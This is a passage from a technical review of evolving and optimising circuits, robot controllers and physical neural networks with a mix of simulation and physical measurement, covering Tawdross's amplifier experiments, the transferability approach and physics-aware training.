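The new method therefore starts from the figures an engineer would expect on a data sheet. For an operational amplifier, a standard part of sensor electronics, these include the open-loop gain (how strongly it amplifies the difference between its two inputs without feedback) and the offset (a small error voltage at its input). Some of these figures are slow or expensive to measure. To find the open-loop gain, the test bench has to cancel the offset and supply a precise signal of a few microvolts. Measuring the amplifier's frequency response takes a long time at low frequencies and requires expensive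 equipment at high frequencies.

Tawdross's solution is to divide the specifications into two sets. The program simulates those that are hard to measure and don't change much with temperature or manufacturing differences. On the chip, it measures those that are easy to measure and sensitive to such changes. Every candidate goes through both the simulator and the chip, as in combined scoring, but the two supply figures for different specifications.

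For each specification o, with target s and simulated or measured value m, the error is

fₒ = 0 if the target is met, and |mₒ − sₒ| / sₒ otherwise.

The program adds the errors, each multiplied by a weight kₒ that the designer chooses:

F = Σ kₒ fₒ.

A lower total is better, and a candidate that meets every target scores zero.

Tawdross combines simulation and measurement for a different purpose than JPL did. JPL compared each circuit's simulated and measured responses with the same target, so that one test could expose an error in the other. Tawdross uses the simulator to avoid measurements, and each figure is checked only once unless the designer puts it in both sets.

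### How an exploit survives the division

Suppose an amplifier has only two specifications. Its offset must be at most 1 millivolt, which the program measures, and its gain must be at least 74 decibels (about 5,000), which it simulates. The weights are 1 for the offset and 15 for the gain, as in Tawdross's experiments, but the two candidates are invented:

| Candidate | Measured offset | Simulated gain | Real gain | Total error |
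|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator-only exploit | 0.5 mV | 80 dB | 50 dB | 0 |
| Portable amplifier | 0.5 mV | 72 dB | 72 dB | 0.41 |

The exploit wins with a perfect score, although its real gain is only about 316. Combined scoring would also measure the gain and average the two errors. The exploit would then score 2.4, and the portable amplifier would win with 0.41.

The other measurements might not show the problem, because Tawdross took most of them with the amplifier connected as a buffer, which should copy its input. Even with a gain of 316, a buffer copies its input to within about 0.3%. But in a sensor circuit that needed to multiply a signal by 100, the same amplifier would multiply it by only 76.

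Chip-only exploits matter less here than they did at JPL, because the chip used in the search is also the one that will run the final circuit. A circuit that depends on a peculiarity of that chip is acceptable as long as the peculiarity lasts. If it changes, the system can run the search again.

### Safeguards

The most important safeguard is fixed wiring. The program can only choose the sizes of components in a standard amplifier circuit, whereas JPL's program chose the wiring and left the sizes alone. This rules out floating gates and inputs that feed current into the wrong place. It also means engineers already know roughly how the circuit should behave. For larger circuits, such as filters, the program first optimises the amplifier and then the parts around it.

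A circuit with standard wiring can still have an unconventional design. Tawdross let paired transistors have different sizes so that the search could compensate for manufacturing differences. In the amplifier whose results the thesis reports, eight of the eleven transistors ended up at the maximum width of 258 micrometres.

A second safeguard is to simulate quantities that hardly vary from chip to chip, since a simulation can predict them without details of the particular chip. This protects against differences between chips, but not against an error in the model that affects all of them.

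Tawdross also recommends leaving a margin, so that the circuit still meets the application's needs if a simulated figure is somewhat wrong. The designer has to build this margin into the target, because the error drops to zero once the target is met and further improvement can't reduce it.

Finally, the program can use an accurate transistor model, feed the chip's measured temperature into the simulation, and evaluate some specifications both in the simulator and on the chip. Tawdross's example is settling time, the time the output takes to become steady after a sudden change. The test bench can confirm that the output becomes steady, while the simulator can resolve times too short for the bench to measure. This comes closest to JPL's idea, although the two evaluations may have different targets. In the mixed experiments, each specification was evaluated either in the simulator or on the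 chip, but not both.

### The amplifier experiments

The chip contained a programmable operational amplifier designed by Tawdross's colleague Senthil Kumar Lakshmanan and made in a 0.35-micron CMOS process. Its standard Miller circuit has eleven transistors, a resistor and a capacitor. Each of these transistors is itself a row of eleven, with widths from 1 to 128 micrometres, which switches can connect or disconnect. The resistor and capacitor are adjustable in 255 steps. Together the thirteen components allow more than 10³¹ combinations, compared with 16.8 million for JPL's single cell.

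To search them, Tawdross used a hierarchical version of particle swarm optimisation instead of a genetic algorithm. In the basic method, each candidate is a particle, a point x whose coordinates are the component sizes, and it moves through the space of possible designs with a velocity v. At each iteration,

v ← w v + c₁ r₁ (p − x) + c₂ r₂ (g − x), and then x ← x + v,

where p is the best point the particle has found so far, g is the best point found by the particles it follows, and r₁ and r₂ are random numbers between 0 and 1. The particle therefore keeps some of its old motion while being pulled towards both good points. Tawdross set c₁ and c₂ to 2.05 and reduced w from 0.9 to 0.4 during the run, so that the particles explored widely at first and settled down later.

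Each of the ten mixed runs used 20 particles and 300 iterations, or about 6,000 evaluations. A data acquisition card and a few simple circuits took the measurements, and the program averaged five readings to reduce noise. The other figures came from NGSPICE, a free simulator.

A run took about 75 minutes, or roughly 0.75 seconds per candidate. Simulating everything on the same computer took about two hours for the same number of candidates, or roughly 1.2 seconds each. Runs that used only measurements, and left out the specifications that are hard to measure, took about 0.24 seconds per candidate. Simulation was therefore still the slow part, and the larger saving was in test equipment.

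These are the results that Tawdross gives for one of the best amplifiers:

| Specification | What it describes | Target | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common-mode range | Usable range of input voltages | ≥ 2 V | 2.18 V | Chip |
| Slew rate, rising and falling | Fastest change of the output | ≥ 0.01 V/µs | 0.048 and 0.05 V/µs | Chip |
| Settling time, rising and falling | Time to reach a steady output | ≤ 100 µs | 10 µs for both | Chip |
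| Offset | Error voltage at the input | ≤ 1 mV | 0.98 mV | Chip |
| Output swing | Range of output voltages | ≥ 2 V | 2.16 V | Chip |
| Power consumption | Power used at rest | ≤ 5 mW | 1.54 mW | Chip |
| Open-loop gain | Amplification without feedback | ≥ 74 dB | 79.8 dB | Simulator |
| Common-mode rejection | Suppression of a voltage shared by both inputs | ≥ 60 dB | 42.4 dB | Simulator |
| Supply rejection | Suppression of changes in the supply | ≥ 60 dB | 61.5 dB | Simulator |
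| Output resistance | Resistance in series with the output | ≤ 40 kΩ | 13.9 kΩ | Simulator |
| Bandwidth | Range of usable frequencies | ≥ 10 MHz | 25 MHz | Simulator |
| Phase margin | Safety margin against oscillation | ≥ 60° | 62.0° | Simulator |

The amplifier met 13 of its 14 targets, counting rising and falling values separately. It missed only the target for common-mode rejection, which at 42.4 decibels was between seven and eight times weaker than specified. This shortfall matters in sensor electronics because interference often reaches both inputs at once. The miss had little effect on the search because the specification had a weight of only 0.1, so it added 0.03 to the total error. Missing the gain target by the same proportion would have added 4.4.

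The test bench limited the speeds that could be measured. It took one sample every 10 microseconds, so it could not record a settling time below 10 microseconds or, with a step of half a volt, a slew rate above 0.05 volts per microsecond. The amplifier reached both limits and may have been much faster. In one of the simulation-only experiments, the output settled in less than 0.4 microseconds.

Tawdross also applied the method to a larger amplifier, a folded cascode with 25 components, which needed at least about 500 iterations. The example in the thesis met 12 of its 14 targets and came within 3% of the other two, one of which was measured and the other simulated.

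A more serious problem with the simulated figures is that the simulation left out the resistance of the switches inside the programmable components, which was several kilohms on the real chip. Tawdross omitted it because a second chip, then in production, would have wider switches, and acknowledges in the thesis that the omission made the real chip's behaviour differ from the simulation. The table therefore combines eight figures for the real amplifier with six for an idealised one. Tawdross does not report measuring any of those six on the chip, so the experiment can't show whether the real amplifier met the simulated specifications.

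The group could have checked the model without expensive equipment in every run, by taking a few finished amplifiers to a well-equipped laboratory and measuring the six missing figures once. A cheaper partial check would have been to simulate the eight measured figures as well. If the model had got the offset or the output swing badly wrong, the group would have had little reason to trust its value for the gain.

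According to the thesis abstract, its methods meet industrial specifications with a low-cost test set-up. For the mixed method, the results support the claim about cost better than the claim about meeting specifications. They show that the search can find sizes that satisfy nearly all the targets as evaluated, but the thesis does not report how many of the ten runs did so.

Tawdross tested the mixed method only under steady conditions, not the changing ones for which the chip was intended. In runs that used only measurements, the chip sat under a soldering tool that gradually heated up to 150°C, and the search readjusted the amplifier without starting again. Mixed runs on a heated chip would also have required giving the simulator the chip's temperature.

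A small embedded computer would also struggle to run SPICE. Tawdross ran the measurement-only search on a 400-megahertz processor but used a desktop computer for the mixed runs. The thesis proposes replacing SPICE with simple equations or a neural network trained in advance on simulated amplifiers. This replacement would be faster, but the search could then exploit the network's errors as well as those of SPICE, and the chip would still not be used to check the results.

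### Kaiserslautern's return to the chip

König's group later moved away from simulation during the search. In *Integrated Sensor Electronic Front-Ends with Self-X Capabilities*, Alraho, Zaman and colleagues (2022) describe JPL's method and Tawdross's, and object to both on the grounds that simulation is less accurate than measurement and too slow for a chip that has to recalibrate itself in use.

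The designers still had to avoid slow measurements, so they looked for quick ones that reveal several faults at once. The program feeds a pure sine wave into the amplifier and measures the total harmonic distortion, the part of the output that appears at multiples of the original frequency. An amplifier that is too slow or has too narrow an input range will distort the wave, so this one figure can stand in for several specifications. Total harmonic distortion doesn't reveal whether the amplifier is close to oscillating, so the program tests that separately with a sudden step in the input.

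A small circuit on the chip also estimates the amplifier's power consumption by converting the amplifier's current into a frequency. In *Low-Cost Indirect Measurements for Power-Efficient In-Field Optimization of Configurable Analog Front-Ends*, Zaman, Alraho and König (2023) report that this frequency rose from 325 kilohertz at 1 milliampere to 4.86 megahertz at 27 milliamperes. The program can use the frequency to reject settings that would draw a dangerous current.

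Alraho and colleagues still relied on simulation for a filter on the same chip. They planned to use a neural network trained on simulated data to estimate the filter's performance from small sensors placed nearby. The chip also arrived late, so all the results in the 2022 paper came from simulation.

When the chip arrived, Zaman (2024), in *Design and Application of Integrated Multi-Sensor Electronics with Self-x Properties*, loaded it with default settings from a simulation that included the electrical effects of the chip's layout, but the amplifier was unstable. A search on the chip then found settings that restored the performance expected from the design, with a distortion of −72 decibels for a 1-megahertz signal. Zaman repeated the search ten times on one chip and ran it once on each of 15 chips.

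This amplifier had a known structure, not an evolved one, so its failure counts against Tawdross's view that free wiring and missing specifications cause the portability problem. It also casts doubt on leaving phase margin to the simulator, since an amplifier with enough phase margin would have been stable. Tawdross's method would probably have caught this fault, because an oscillating output would have failed the measured settling test, but it might have missed a real gain far below the simulated one.

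In a review of earlier work, Zaman credits mixtrinsic evolution with producing robust, general solutions, but the search on the chip in Zaman's thesis does not use it.

### Evolution on commercial chips

The term also appears in work on commercial logic chips. In 2021, Whitley and colleagues revived Thompson's approach of evolving analog circuits directly on such a chip. They cite the JPL paper for the word "mixtrinsic" when listing types of evolvable hardware, but they class their own experiments as intrinsic and score every candidate by measurement.

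Their results include the kind of failure that mixtrinsic evolution was meant to prevent. They evolved an oscillator on one chip and loaded it into three others of the same model. Two gave no output, and the third oscillated at a completely different frequency, around 30 kilohertz. When they heated the original chip to 62°C, the frequency rose by several orders of magnitude before the output dropped to zero. The output recovered once the chip cooled.

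Whitley and colleagues would have had difficulty adding a simulator. Other researchers had made their work possible by working out which part of the chip each configuration bit controls, but a SPICE simulation would also need the electrical properties of the transistors and wires. Rejecting circuits that fail in simulation would not suit their aim of letting evolution use the physical imperfections that simulations leave out.

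## Larger experiments that use both a simulation and the physical device

JPL's AND-gate experiments did not settle how many physical tests a search needs or whether averaging is the best way to use them. Researchers who train robots and optical devices have run larger experiments on similar questions, because their simulations are also convenient but inaccurate. Roboticists call the difference between the simulation and the real device the reality gap.

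### Learning where a simulator is wrong

With robots, physical tests are usually slower than simulations. Each trial takes seconds or minutes, and motors wear out. *Crossing the reality gap in evolutionary robotics by promoting transferable controllers* (Koos, Mouret and Doncieux, 2010) introduced the transferability approach, which needs very few physical trials. *Crossing the Reality Gap* (Mouret, Koos and Doncieux, 2013) explains the approach using a four-legged robot built from a commercial kit.

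The robot has eight motors, which swing back and forth once a second. Two numbers between 0 and 1 control all of them. One sets the position around which the motors swing, and the other sets how far they swing. Fitness is the distance the robot covers in ten seconds.

The researchers first evolved controllers in simulation alone. Over ten runs, the best controllers covered an average of 1,294 millimetres in simulation but only 411 on the real robot. The real distances had a standard deviation of 425 millimetres, so some controllers transferred far better than others. Mouret and colleagues mainly blame the way the simulator models feet slipping on the ground, and add that small errors matter more when a gait is unstable.

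Because there were only two parameters, they could map the whole search space. They ran 5,500 trials on the real robot, which took over 15 hours of walking, and another 5,500 in simulation. The simulated map had four peaks of high fitness, while the real one seemed to have only one. The good regions overlapped only in a small area, but many controllers there covered more than 900 millimetres both in simulation and in reality, about as well as hand-tuned ones. Mixtrinsic evolution depends on such portable solutions, and the maps show that they exist for this robot.

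Nobody could map a larger search space this way, so the transferability approach estimates the disagreement from a few trials. Whenever the program tests a candidate on the robot, it compares the real path of the robot's centre with the simulated path and adds up the squared distances between them. It also describes the candidate by three numbers from the simulation: the distance covered, the average height of the body and the final heading. For an untested candidate, it then estimates the disagreement as a weighted average of the measured ones, in which the most similar candidates count most. In its usual form, this inverse distance weighting is

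D = Σ (Dᵢ / dᵢ^q) / Σ (1 / dᵢ^q),

where Dᵢ is the disagreement measured for tested candidate i, dᵢ is how far that candidate's description lies from the new one's, and q sets how quickly its influence fades. With q = 1, the formula is the same as the one for the voltage of a floating gate, with distances in place of resistances.

The search has two objectives: a long distance in simulation and a small estimated disagreement. It uses NSGA-II, a standard algorithm for several objectives, which favours a candidate unless another is better on one objective and at least as good on the other. In the robot experiment, NSGA-II evolved 40 candidates for 200 generations. Every 20 generations, the program picked the candidate that differed most from the others, tested it on the real robot, and used the result to update its estimate of the disagreement. At the end, it chose the candidate that walked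 furthest in simulation among those whose estimated disagreement was below a user-set limit.

Mouret and colleagues argue that estimating the real fitness directly is harder than predicting when the simulator is wrong, because predicting how far a robot will walk means learning the laws of motion from about ten trials, when the simulator already contains most of them. A simple rule may be enough to predict that the simulator is wrong. For example, many simulated robots jump impossibly high when they hit the ground, so a limit on height would detect these cases.

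### How well the robot method worked

Each run used about 8,000 evaluations in simulation and about ten on the robot. Combined scoring, which also tests every candidate on the robot, would have taken 22 hours of walking per run.

Mouret and colleagues compared the method with several alternatives, with at least ten runs of each:

- evolution directly on the robot, with 20 trials
- evolution in simulation alone
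- evolution in simulation, followed by ten steps of fine-tuning on the robot
- evolution with a learned estimate of the real fitness, in two versions.

The transferability approach produced the controllers that walked furthest on the real robot, and the difference was statistically significant (p ≤ 0.006). Fine-tuning improved the controllers from simulation, but they remained much worse than these. The learned fitness estimates did better than simulation alone, though not significantly better than evolution directly on the robot. The transferability controllers walked about as far in reality as in simulation, but fell short of the best possible distance, about 1,500 millimetres in both.

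This is much stronger evidence than JPL's ten mixed runs because it includes repeated runs of every method and a statistical test. However, the task was easy. Mouret and colleagues point out that it had only two parameters and many good solutions. They got similar results in a second experiment with a maze. *Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire for a Walking Robot* (2013) cites a result that the same approach reached with 11 tests on a physical robot and 200,000 evaluations in simulation.

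None of the alternatives averaged the simulated and real scores, so the experiment doesn't test JPL's rule directly. The example in the earlier table shows how averaging differs from using separate objectives. Averaging ranks a mild exploit that scores 1.0 in the simulator and 0.7 on the chip above a portable circuit that scores 0.8 in both. With separate objectives, both circuits survive, because the exploit has the better simulated score and the portable circuit has the smaller disagreement, 0 against 0.3. The portable circuit then wins if the designer accepts a disagreement of at most 0.1, but the exploit wins if the limit is 0.4.

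When the disagreement is the difference between the two scores, the designer's limit on it also limits how far the chip score can fall below the simulated score. A circuit with a simulated score of 0.8 and a disagreement of no more than 0.1 must score at least 0.7 on the chip. An average score of 0.8 guarantees only 0.6 on the chip, because the simulated score could be the maximum of 1.0.

But the guarantee holds only if the disagreement value is correct, and for most candidates the transferability approach has only an estimate. Combined scoring measures every candidate, so it could use the true disagreement as a second objective, but this would require many more tests. The robot experiment both kept the objectives separate and used a few carefully chosen real trials, so it doesn't show how much each change contributed to the improvement.

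### Physical tests inside an evolutionary run

An earlier experiment used the physical robot for selection at regular intervals. Adams (2006), in *Evolutionary, Developmental Neural Networks for Robust Robotic Control*, a doctoral thesis at MIT, used micro.adam, a robot made by Julius Popp. It is a ring that rests on small wheels and carries one motorised arm. If the arm moves at the right moments, its weight makes the ring turn. Adams evolved neural networks to control the arm and turn the ring as far as possible in ten seconds. Fitness was the square of the number of turns, averaged over five trials.

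Each run of evolution in simulation alone evaluated 37,500 networks, which would have taken about three weeks of trials on the robot. None of the winners made the real ring turn all the way round, while a simple controller that Adams wrote by hand typically produced a little over five turns.

To find out why, Adams tested the best network of every generation on the robot during another simulated run. The real scores fluctuated wildly while the simulated ones improved, and successes became rarer as the run went on. The best network of generation 22 scored 75.7 in simulation, or almost nine turns, but managed less than half a turn on the robot. Four generations later, the best network scored lower in simulation, at 66.3, but did better on the robot, scoring 18.4 and 11.6 in two tests, or about three to four turns.

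Adams traced the difference to a single connection in the later network, which pushed the arm up when the ring was in a certain position. The simulated ring had enough momentum to keep turning without this connection, but the real one fell back. The first network was therefore an exploit that worked only in the simulator, and its cause was known. The JPL group never established the cause for its AND gate.

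The second network easily beats the first on the robot, but averaging the simulation and robot scores would put it only narrowly ahead. The first would average about 38 and the second between 39 and 42, depending on which robot test is used. If the first had scored 12% higher in simulation, it would have had the higher average with either test.

Adams's solution was to alternate between simulation and the robot:

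1. Run evolution ten times in simulation, with 150 networks for three generations each.
2. Test the best network from each run on the robot.
3. Group similar networks together, and let the robot scores decide how many offspring each group leaves.
4. Start the next ten simulated runs from those offspring.

This takes one robot test for every 450 simulated evaluations. It resembles the version of complementary scoring in which the whole population switches between evaluators, but here only a few selected candidates reach the robot. An exploit can spread for three generations within a simulated run, but then the best candidate that uses it has to work on the robot, or its lineage will probably end. Adams found by trial and error that 15 to 20 generations between robot tests were too many.

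Adams ran this method three times. During each run, the networks' performance on the robot improved and approached that of the hand-written controller. The best run nearly matched the controller, though it was the worst of the three in simulation. Three runs are too few to establish a success rate, and the thesis doesn't compare the method with averaging. But the difference from using simulation alone is large, and achieving it took very few physical tests.

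The thesis also shows the risk of relying on one device. If the arm's centre position was slightly wrong, evolution could adapt to that fault. Dirt also built up on the wheels. With clean wheels, the ring got stuck 10 to 20 times in the first hour, but after eight to ten hours it often got stuck several times while the program was preparing a single test. Controllers tested late in a run therefore faced a harder task than those tested early. Adams suggests using several copies of the robot, which would save time and favour controllers that work on all of them.

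Adams evolved controllers for a robot with a fixed body. Evolving the body as well is closer to evolving a circuit's wiring, because every candidate is a different machine. Buchanan, Le Goff and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified Framework for Software-Hardware Integration in Evolutionary Robotics*, emphasise that the reality gap then differs from one robot to the next. They cite an earlier study in which robots that dragged themselves along had a larger gap than robots that walked. This is a reason not to give the simulator a single fixed weight, since it is more reliable for some designs than for others.

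### Using the simulator for direction

Mouret and Adams both used the simulator to score candidates. A simulator can also show how to change a design to improve it, which is the kind of information used to train a neural network. A procedure called backpropagation calculates the gradient, which is how a small change in each of the network's adjustable parameters would affect the error. The program then adjusts all the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

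*Deep physical neural networks trained with backpropagation* (Wright, Onodera and colleagues, 2022) applied this to physical systems that act as neural networks. In one of them, a laser pulse carries both the data and the adjustable parameters through a crystal, and the spectrum of the output light gives the answer. Measuring the output doesn't reveal the gradient, and finding it by changing one parameter at a time would require a separate measurement for each parameter.

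The usual solution is to train a digital model of the device and copy the final parameters to the real one. Wright and colleagues instead divide the work, in a method they call physics-aware training. The device produces the output, y = f_device(x, θ), from the data x and the parameters θ. The program compares this real output with the target to get the error. It then uses the model f_model only to estimate how the parameters affect the output, and updates them:

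θ ← θ − η (∂f_model/∂θ)ᵀ (∂L/∂y),

where L is the loss, a number that measures the error, and η is the size of the step. The last factor comes from the measured output.

A device with one parameter shows why a wrong model does less harm here. Suppose its real output is 0.8θ + 0.3, the model predicts an output of θ, and the target is 1. Training on the model alone gives θ = 1, for which the real device produces 1.1. Physics-aware training continues until the measured output is 1, at θ = 0.875. The model's slope is 1 instead of 0.8, which changes only the speed of the search. If the model's slope were negative, however, every step would make the output worse.

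With many parameters, the condition is similar. A small step −ηg, where g is the estimated gradient, changes the loss by about −η g · ∇L, where ∇L is the true gradient. The loss falls if g · ∇L is positive, which means that the angle between the two gradients is less than 90°. The model can therefore be wrong about the output and still provide a useful gradient.

Physical networks often have several layers, each taking the previous layer's output as its input. In a simulation, errors accumulate from layer to layer. Physics-aware training measures the real output of each layer, so the model starts each layer from the correct input.

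The effect was large in an experiment on spoken vowels, where the optical system had to recognise seven vowels from measurements of their frequencies. Physics-aware training reached 93% accuracy on recordings not used in training, while parameters trained on the model alone never got above about 40% on the real device. This happened even though the model's typical error was only 1% to 2% for each part of the output, and the researchers had added realistic noise to the simulation-only runs. The test set had only 49 recordings, but its small size can't explain a difference of over 50 percentage points.

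The researchers also trained three kinds of device to recognise handwritten digits. A vibrating metal plate reached 87% accuracy, and a combination of optical and digital processing reached 97%. An electronic circuit with a transistor, built from ordinary components on a breadboard, reached 93%, although its model had errors of 5% to 10%. The trained parameters rescaled the circuit's input voltages, while its wiring and components stayed the same.

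### How much the model still matters

Physics-aware training still needs a model, and a better model helps. Several of the same researchers tested this on a programmable optical chip. In *Lithography-free in situ photonic inverse design*, Zhao, Stein and colleagues (2026) projected patterns of light onto a thin slab of lithium niobate. The pattern changes how light travels through about 10,000 small regions of the slab, so a new pattern turns the slab into a different device.

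One task was to send four beams to four outputs in a new order. With a carefully fitted model, physics-aware training reduced the crosstalk, the light that ended up in the wrong output, to −27 decibels, a power ratio of about 0.2%. With a slightly less accurate model, physics-aware training gave about −20 decibels, or 1%, and training on the model alone gave about −15 decibels, or 3%. Measuring the real device therefore cut the crosstalk to about a third of the level from training on the model alone, but it did not fully make up for the weaker model.

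A model based only on physics did not work well across tasks, so Zhao and colleagues added a neural network to correct it and fitted the whole model to 500,000 measurements of the chip, which took about 43 hours. After that, each design took up to 20 minutes. The four-beam task needed about 400 more measurements, four in each of 100 rounds. The total is about 500,400 if the measurements used to fit the model are included. Counting only the 400 is reasonable for a laboratory that designs many devices on the same chip, because the model remained accurate for weeks.

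Reviews of the field treat the method as an improvement, but an incomplete one. Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues (2024), who include some of the method's inventors, note in *Training of Physical Neural Networks* that training is slow if a device's settings can change only slowly, and that even an approximate model of a large, complex system is hard to build. Spall, Guo and Lvovsky (2025), in a chapter of *Roadmap on Neuromorphic Photonics*, call the method a "partial solution" to the mismatch between an optical network and its simulation.

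*Beyond Silicon* (2026), a review of physical computing, warns that networks trained only in simulation can come to depend on errors in the model, much as an evolved circuit can. It describes learning inside the device, which would estimate its own gradients, as the most ambitious way to close the gap between model and device. *Training deep physical neural networks with local physical information bottleneck* (2026) also says that hybrid methods reduce this gap, but instead proposes giving each physical unit its own training goal.

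### Mixing simulated and real training data

Some recent work on robot arms uses a formula that looks almost identical to combined scoring. *Sim-and-Real Co-Training* (2025) describes training a control program to imitate recorded demonstrations, most of them simulated and a smaller number real. The program minimises

L = α L_sim + (1 − α) L_real,

where L_sim and L_real measure how far its actions differ from those in the two sets of recordings, and α is the weight of the simulation. Unlike a fitness score, neither number requires running the control program during training. The physical cost lies in recording the real demonstrations beforehand.

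*HyperSim* (2026) treats α as the probability that the next training example comes from the simulation. This use of α is closer to complementary scoring. The paper sets α slightly below 1 so that a small amount of real data corrects a very large amount of simulated data.

For this kind of training, the two versions are equivalent on average, because the gradient of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the gradients. Combined and complementary scoring are not equivalent in this way under tournament selection.

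The weight given to real data and the amount of it are separate choices. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Sim-and-Real Co-Training in Generative Robot Policies* (2026) tests eight weights for the real data, from 0 to 1, with about 3,000 simulated demonstrations. Simply pooling the data would give the real demonstrations a weight of 0.016, which implies there were about 50 of them. At a weight of 0.5, each real demonstration would count as much as about 60 simulated ones.

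Some of these experiments replace the real robot with a second simulator that differs from the first in appearance, physics, or both. The researchers therefore know exactly how the two differ and can see how each kind of difference affects training.

The same design would suit mixtrinsic evolution, since JPL's matching experiments with combined scoring used only equal weights. A group could use a SPICE model with simple resistors for switches as the simulator, and a more detailed SPICE model in place of the chip. It could then add one difference at a time, such as unequal leakage or stray capacitance, and find out which weights produce circuits that work in both. The group would still have to confirm the result on a real chip, but with far fewer runs.

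### From robots and networks to transistor circuits

The robot experiments suggest that mixtrinsic evolution may not need to score every candidate with the slower evaluator, which in JPL's set-up was often SPICE. A program could measure all the candidates on the chip, simulate a few very different ones, and learn to estimate how much the simulator and chip would disagree on the rest. A combined run of 900 candidates might then need dozens of simulations instead of 900.

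But this would work only if the simulator's errors were about the same size for similar circuits. A small change to one of the quadruped's two parameters usually changes its gait only slightly, but opening one switch on the transistor array can leave a gate floating and make the simulation useless. Ten tests of a robot with two parameters are therefore weak evidence of how many tests a circuit with 24 switches would need.

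Circuits would also need a different kind of description from gaits. Mouret and colleagues described a gait by what the robot did in simulation. But two circuits can have the same output in SPICE even though only one depends on a floating gate, so an estimate based on output alone would treat them as equally portable. A better description would include the switch settings and the number of gates without a closed connection, both of which the program can read from the netlist.

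Physics-aware training is harder to apply to wiring because a switch that is either open or closed has no gradient. Half-open switches, which JPL used in runs in 1999, may offer a way round this. Their resistances varied continuously, so a simulator could calculate the effect of changing each one, and the chip's T-gates could in principle take intermediate values too. The final circuit would still need every switch to be fully open or fully closed, and it might behave differently once they were set that way.

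Component sizes suit this approach better. In Tawdross's amplifier, the transistor widths were adjustable in small steps, so SPICE could be used to choose the changes and the chip to measure the results. This would correct errors in the simulated values of anything that can be measured on the chip, but not in the open-loop gain, which Tawdross evaluated in the simulator.

Physics-aware training also has a different aim. It looks for parameters that work on the device, whether or not the model predicts the same output, so it could settle on an exploit that works only on the chip. This is acceptable for a device that only has to do its job, but Stoica and colleagues wanted circuits that engineers could then analyse in SPICE. To find such circuits, the program still has to reward agreement between the simulation and the chip, as the transferability approach does.

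These experiments also don't test JPL's claim about other hardware. Adams and Zhao and colleagues evaluated their results on the same device they used during the search. Wright and colleagues expect physics-aware training to tolerate differences between devices because it averages out noise, but averaging doesn't remove a fixed flaw in one chip.

The benefit of physical tests depends on how good the simulation already is. Wright and colleagues note that large-scale training in simulation alone had succeeded only with analogue electronics, which have accurate models and well-controlled manufacturing. They recommend their own method for devices that are at the limits of manufacturing tolerances, operate outside their usual range, or are not based on conventional electronics. JPL's NAND/NOR gate, fabricated in an ordinary CMOS process, needed no physical tests during evolution. The transistor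 array has leaky switches and floating gates, so it is closer to the cases where Wright and colleagues would expect such tests to help.
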